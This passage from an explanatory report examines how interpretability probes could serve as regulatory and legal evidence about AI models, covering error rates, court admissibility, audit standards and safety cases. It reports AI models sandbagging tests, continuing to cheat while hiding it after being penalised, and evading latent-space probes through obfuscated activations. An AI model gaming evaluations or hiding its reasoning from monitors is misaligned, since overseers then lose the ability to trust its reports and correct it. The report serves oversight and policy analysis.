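| Faulty | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged models (28%) are faulty, although people often expect a figure near 95%. Sound models outnumber faulty ones by so much that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

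The probe is still useful, because the supervisor can investigate 68 lenders instead of 1,000 and expect to find 19 of the 20 faulty models. A flag raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 28%, well above the 3% threshold for an inquiry. But if she fined all 68 lenders, 49 would be innocent. The flag would not even meet the civil standard, because a flagged model is more likely to be sound than faulty.

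To see how much further evidence she needs, it helps to use odds. The probe flags faulty models 19 times as often as sound ones (95% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 19:

20/980 × 19 ≈ 0.39, which is a probability of 28%

A second test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the probability to 88%, provided its errors were independent of the probe's. Rerunning the probe would not meet this condition. In the British sandbagging game, the probes responded to an innocent model's double negatives and would have done so on every run. A better second test would be to suppress the direction and rerun past applications, or to compare acceptance rates among real applicants with similar finances.

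A positive probe result also justifies much more confidence in an investigation than in routine screening, because the supervisor starts with grounds for suspicion. If complaints and acceptance rates had already suggested a 30% chance that a lender was using postcodes, a positive result would raise that chance to 89%.

A clean result is even more impressive if the 95% detection rate holds, because only one of the 932 unflagged models is then faulty, about 0.1%. But researchers would normally measure that rate on networks in which they had planted the fault themselves. Suppose the probe catches only 40% of the faults that arise naturally. It would then find 8 of the 20 faulty models, leaving 12 among the 943 unflagged models, or 1.3%. The supervisor started at 2%, so she would have learned very little from the clean result, and she couldn't tell from the result itself which detection rate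 applied.

The 5% false-alarm rate is hard to establish too. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, researchers would have to run the probe on about 60 sound models without a false alarm. The British game had three sound models. For a large language model, it is also unclear how anyone would certify that the 60 were sound.

### What an American judge would ask about the finding

If the case goes to a US federal court, the testimony of the overseer's expert must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case.

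A 2023 amendment added that the party offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. Under the rule, the trial judge decides only whether the jury hears the evidence, and the overseer must still prove that the lender discriminated.

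Judges assess reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, and no single factor is decisive.

| Daubert factor | How the postcode finding does |
|---|---|
| Can experts test the method, and have they? | Well, if the lender's expert can suppress the same direction, try random ones and rerun the applications |
| Has it been through peer review? | Fairly well, although two contradictory accounts of one small network both passed |
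| Does it have a known error rate? | Poorly for natural faults |
| Do standards control how people use it? | Poorly, because the analyst chooses the layer, the measure and the comparison |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Partly: they accept that interventions reveal effects, but disagree about larger explanations |

Whether the finding can support the decision could depend on how the expert words her conclusion. Suppose she testifies that suppressing this direction reversed 37 of 400 refusals, while suppressing random directions of the same length reversed at most two. The lender's expert can check each number without a theory of how the rest of the network works. If she adds that the network "regards people from district B as unreliable", that is an interpretation her experiment did not test. A judge could reasonably admit the first statement and exclude the second.

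A regulator may never have to meet the Daubert test. American agencies can generally consider evidence in their own hearings that a court would keep from a jury, though a court can later overturn a decision that lacks substantial evidence. The EU's courts weigh evidence freely and have no equivalent of Rule 702. The Daubert factors are still useful to regulators in both places, because a company that challenges a decision will attack the method on the same points.

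### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, such as a facial-recognition match introduced by someone who ran the system without knowing how it works. The party would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. The postcode finding would not normally fall under this rule, because an expert would present it.

But some interpretability tools are themselves AI systems. One language model may label another model's features or translate that model's activations into sentences. Even a probe makes predictions, which could bring it within the draft's definition of artificial intelligence. Rule 707 would apply if a company filed such output as proof that its model was safe and called no witness to explain how the tool produced it.

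The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. After a period of public comment, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 to study a revised draft rather than advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years away. At a hearing in Boston on 15 October, expert panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts. By 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

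The draft's explanatory note still shows how the committee approaches opaque systems. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices, where good performance can make up for a missing explanation.

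The note also tells judges to consider whether the validation took place in circumstances similar to the case, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. A detection rate measured on planted faults would be open to challenge on the first point. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) reports that owners of proprietary tools are reluctant to reveal their methods, which makes access a problem too. The same problem would arise if a developer offered clean probe results in its own defence but refused to let the other side run the probe.

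Ontario is closer to adopting a rule on AI-generated evidence. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals, reports that parties would have to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used. The other side could then start checking the evidence, but training methods and prompts are not enough to repeat an experiment on activations.

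### Eight requirements for a mechanistic audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, asks what it would mean to "understand" a model well enough to govern it. It sets eight requirements, which cover an audit from the first question to the final repair:

- Experts in the field where the model operates define the safety property. For the lender, a specialist in discrimination law might decide what counts as relying on a postcode.
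- Technical auditors locate the circuits responsible for that property and validate them.
- The auditors translate the explanation into the field's own concepts and estimate its coverage, meaning how much of the behaviour it accounts for.
- If someone corrects the model, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check it for side effects.

According to the paper, current methods fail two critical requirements. They cannot automatically locate circuits in large models or faithfully translate their findings into the field's concepts with measured coverage.

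The difficulty of locating circuits limits how many models a regulator can examine. In the lender's case, one team might spend weeks finding the component that carries the postcode. A supervisor who oversees hundreds of lenders could not do this for each of them, so she would have to reserve it for those already under suspicion.

The translation problem is more serious for penalties. A regulator issuing a fine must name a breach of the law, and no law prohibits high activation in a layer 12 component. Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels activate. Coverage matters just as much. If the postcode mechanism explains 37 of 400 refusals, its coverage is about 9%, but a judge told only that "the network uses postcodes" could assume a much larger share.

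Researchers had already acknowledged many of these gaps. The governance questions listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) include whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent, or trace the chain of mechanisms that led to an incident. A regulator who needs either of these today would be asking for something that researchers list as unsolved.

### Who checks the auditors' methods?

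No professional body has yet set standards for how many random controls a mechanistic auditor should run or what the auditor should report. In a 2026 paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Lan and colleagues say they want researchers to develop such standards in public. They propose a platform where people can post failed replications, partial results and criticism of published studies at any time. Peer review happens once, before publication, and later corrections are often scattered across forum posts and private messages.

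Experts would turn the practices that hold up on the platform into guidelines. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone later showed that a probe had detected formatting instead of harmful intent, anyone could find every conclusion that relied on that probe. A regulator would need this information to decide whether to reopen an old case.

The proposal has precedents in biology and medicine. Biologists have a minimum reporting standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, and medical researchers use a framework called GRADE to rate the quality of clinical evidence. Both let a reader quickly see what is missing from a study, though neither guarantees that the study is right.

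Lan and colleagues warn against adopting or trusting an audit system before it has been tested and refined in practice. They also worry that a study could seem more rigorous than it is because it passed a checklist. Writing these guidelines into law now would therefore go further than they recommend. But a regulator can already use individual checks, such as asking whether an interpretability method "finds" the same fault in a network with scrambled weights.

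### Interpretability in a safety case

A developer can also use an interpretability finding to argue for a release. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

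An example of the first kind is a developer's claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack because it failed the relevant tests. A sceptic replies that the model may have failed on purpose. The developer answers that training on correct solutions did not raise the scores and that probes for deception found nothing. The probes have a supporting role, since they help to show that the model did not fail deliberately.

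A reviewer can check how much the case for release depends on the probe results by setting them aside. If the case still holds because the training experiment was thorough, the probes add some confidence and do little harm if they are wrong. If it no longer holds, the release depends on a clean result from a method with an unknown detection rate, and the reviewer should ask for other evidence. Anthropic's use of internal evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably pass this test, since the company suppressed features mainly to see how far it could trust its behavioural results.

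Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governance frameworks require evidence of properties that tests of outputs cannot verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Internal methods cannot yet verify that absence either, so a regulator who insists on proof of it may get an assurance that the evidence doesn't support. She could ask for a claim that evidence can support, such as that named methods would have found a specified kind of hidden objective in a stated share of test models.

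### Will the methods become good enough?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known optimist about interpretability. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes the goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had by then found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

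The results since then make the 2027 goal look ambitious. Internal tools have found real faults, but in *AuditBench*, the largest comparison, they added little to ordinary chat and did worse than good prompting. It is too early to judge the longer forecast, and tools such as the Jacobian lens appeared after the essay. A forecast gives a regulator reason to prepare staff and access agreements, but it is not evidence about a model awaiting release now.

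Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to design models to be inspectable from the start. The models would have separable parts and keep unalterable logs that link each decision to the circuits involved. Auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers could use this evidence. An insurer, for instance, might examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are before setting a premium.

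An insurer would also need to know how often models with fragile circuits cause losses, and nobody has collected that data. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that current methods take much expert labour and do not scale to frontier models, and that the tools and institutions for governance do not exist at the necessary size. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

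Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking each molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

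Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointing results and conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those components explained the behaviour less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

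That judgment was too harsh even in 2025, given that three teams in an auditing game had found a model's hidden objective, some of them with the help of internal tools. Later work on evaluation awareness has weakened it further. Their argument about compression is less of a problem for a regulator than for a scientist who wants to understand everything. The overseer needs to know only whether the postcode changes the lender's decisions, and she can test that directly. But the argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a whole model from a short description of its mechanisms.

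Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to study the inside of models. They favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. In practice, this is close to probing and steering. An overseer would need the same access to activations whichever side is right, and the postcode experiment would fit into either research programme.

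Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to be a highly reliable way to detect deception in very advanced systems. He still wants to use both as parts of a larger set of defences.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If two methods each miss 20% of faults and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 20%, and the second test adds no protection. The failures differed for Cedar, the sandbagging model that raised the probes' scores but gave innocent-looking answers. Nobody has enough such cases to estimate the overlap, so for now a regulator who adopts Nanda's approach should not multiply the miss rates.

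### Should the law require interpretability?

A law could require companies to build models that people can understand. In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) measured how such a requirement might affect performance. Their example is a car insurer, which must judge who was liable for an accident on permitted grounds, such as running a red light, and not on a driver's nationality. They made BERT, a small language model that sorts text into categories, decide by comparing each sentence of an accident report with eight concepts defined by an expert.

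Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8% on the insurance reports and from 84.2% to 77.4% on a public set of beer reviews, an average loss of 7.34 percentage points. Other versions, which read each sentence in context, lost less, and one slightly beat the original on the beer reviews. But those versions were much worse at matching sentences to the right concept. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how strictly the law limits a model to the permitted concepts.

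Even the strictest version gave the correct concept its highest score only 46% of the time on the insurance data. Kenny and Shah consider about 61% a realistic maximum, because the two companies that labelled the data agreed no more often than that. An insurer could show a regulator that its model uses only permitted concepts, but the model might still apply the wrong one to a particular accident.

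In a user study, people worked faster and with more appropriate confidence with the restricted model than with no AI, but this doesn't show that they would do better with it than with an unrestricted one. The 7.34 points can't be assumed to carry over to a model that writes text and uses tools, because BERT dates from 2018 and the experiment involved only classification. The result still suggests that a mandate may harm the people whose claims the model judges.

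A different kind of law could leave the design alone and require every model to pass an internal test. Developers would then have an incentive to train for the test. If a lender includes a postcode probe in training, it minimises

total loss = prediction error + λ × probe score

where λ sets the importance of passing. The total falls if the network stops using postcodes. It falls just as much if the network stores the postcode in a form that the probe cannot read. OpenAI saw something similar when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model went on cheating without writing about it.

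Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found inputs that made a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless to probes. In some experiments, the probes went from catching every harmful request to catching none, and the attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. The experiments tested outside attackers, not a developer preparing for an inspection, but a developer would probably find evasion easier because it has more control over the model.

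A lender could beat the test without training against it at all. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a faulty network, and the probe misses each with a probability of 5%. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The lender could submit that version believing it had fixed the fault. A regulator can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret, training new probes on the finished model, and requiring companies to record every version they tested.

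A mandate to use a specific method can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, a legislator might well have chosen sparse autoencoders, and a year later Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its basic research on them. Amodei opposes requiring an "AI MRI" at this stage because it is unclear what a law should tell companies to do. He prefers that they disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

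A disclosure rule would spare regulators from choosing an interpretability method and give companies less reason to train their models against one. But if the rule were loosely worded, a company could comply by reporting only its successes. The law would have to require companies to report failures too, along with each method's detection and false-alarm rates and the number and kind of models on which they measured those rates.
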